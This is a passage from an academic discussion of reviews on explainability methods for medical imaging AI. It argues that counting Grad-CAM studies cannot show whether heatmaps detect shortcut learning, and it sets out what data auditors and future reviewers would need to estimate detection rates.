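Most of these reviews were not designed to measure how well explanations detect shortcuts, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not doing so. Fotopoulos and colleagues state that their aim was descriptive mapping, for which counting methods is the right approach. Al-Hammad and colleagues studied how researchers evaluate explanations, and their finding that nobody had tested faithfulness is valuable because it identifies a missing experiment. The lack of detection rates leaves open whether explanations detect shortcuts.

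A developer might defend a submission that contains only Grad-CAM images and a radiologist's approval as standard practice. The reviews suggest that this is largely true, but that standard practice rarely includes the tests an auditor needs. The auditor can therefore ask for a faithfulness test and results from another hospital without assuming that the developer has been unusually careless.

The defence doesn't cover claims that go beyond the mapping. A review that counts heatmaps can't support a statement that heatmaps ensure sound reasoning, however many studies it includes. To estimate a detection rate, future reviewers would have to record, for each experiment, the kind of shortcut, whether the readers had been warned about it, how many models with and without it the readers examined, and how many of each they flagged. The benchmarks that Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues call for could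 supply such data if they also include models without shortcuts.
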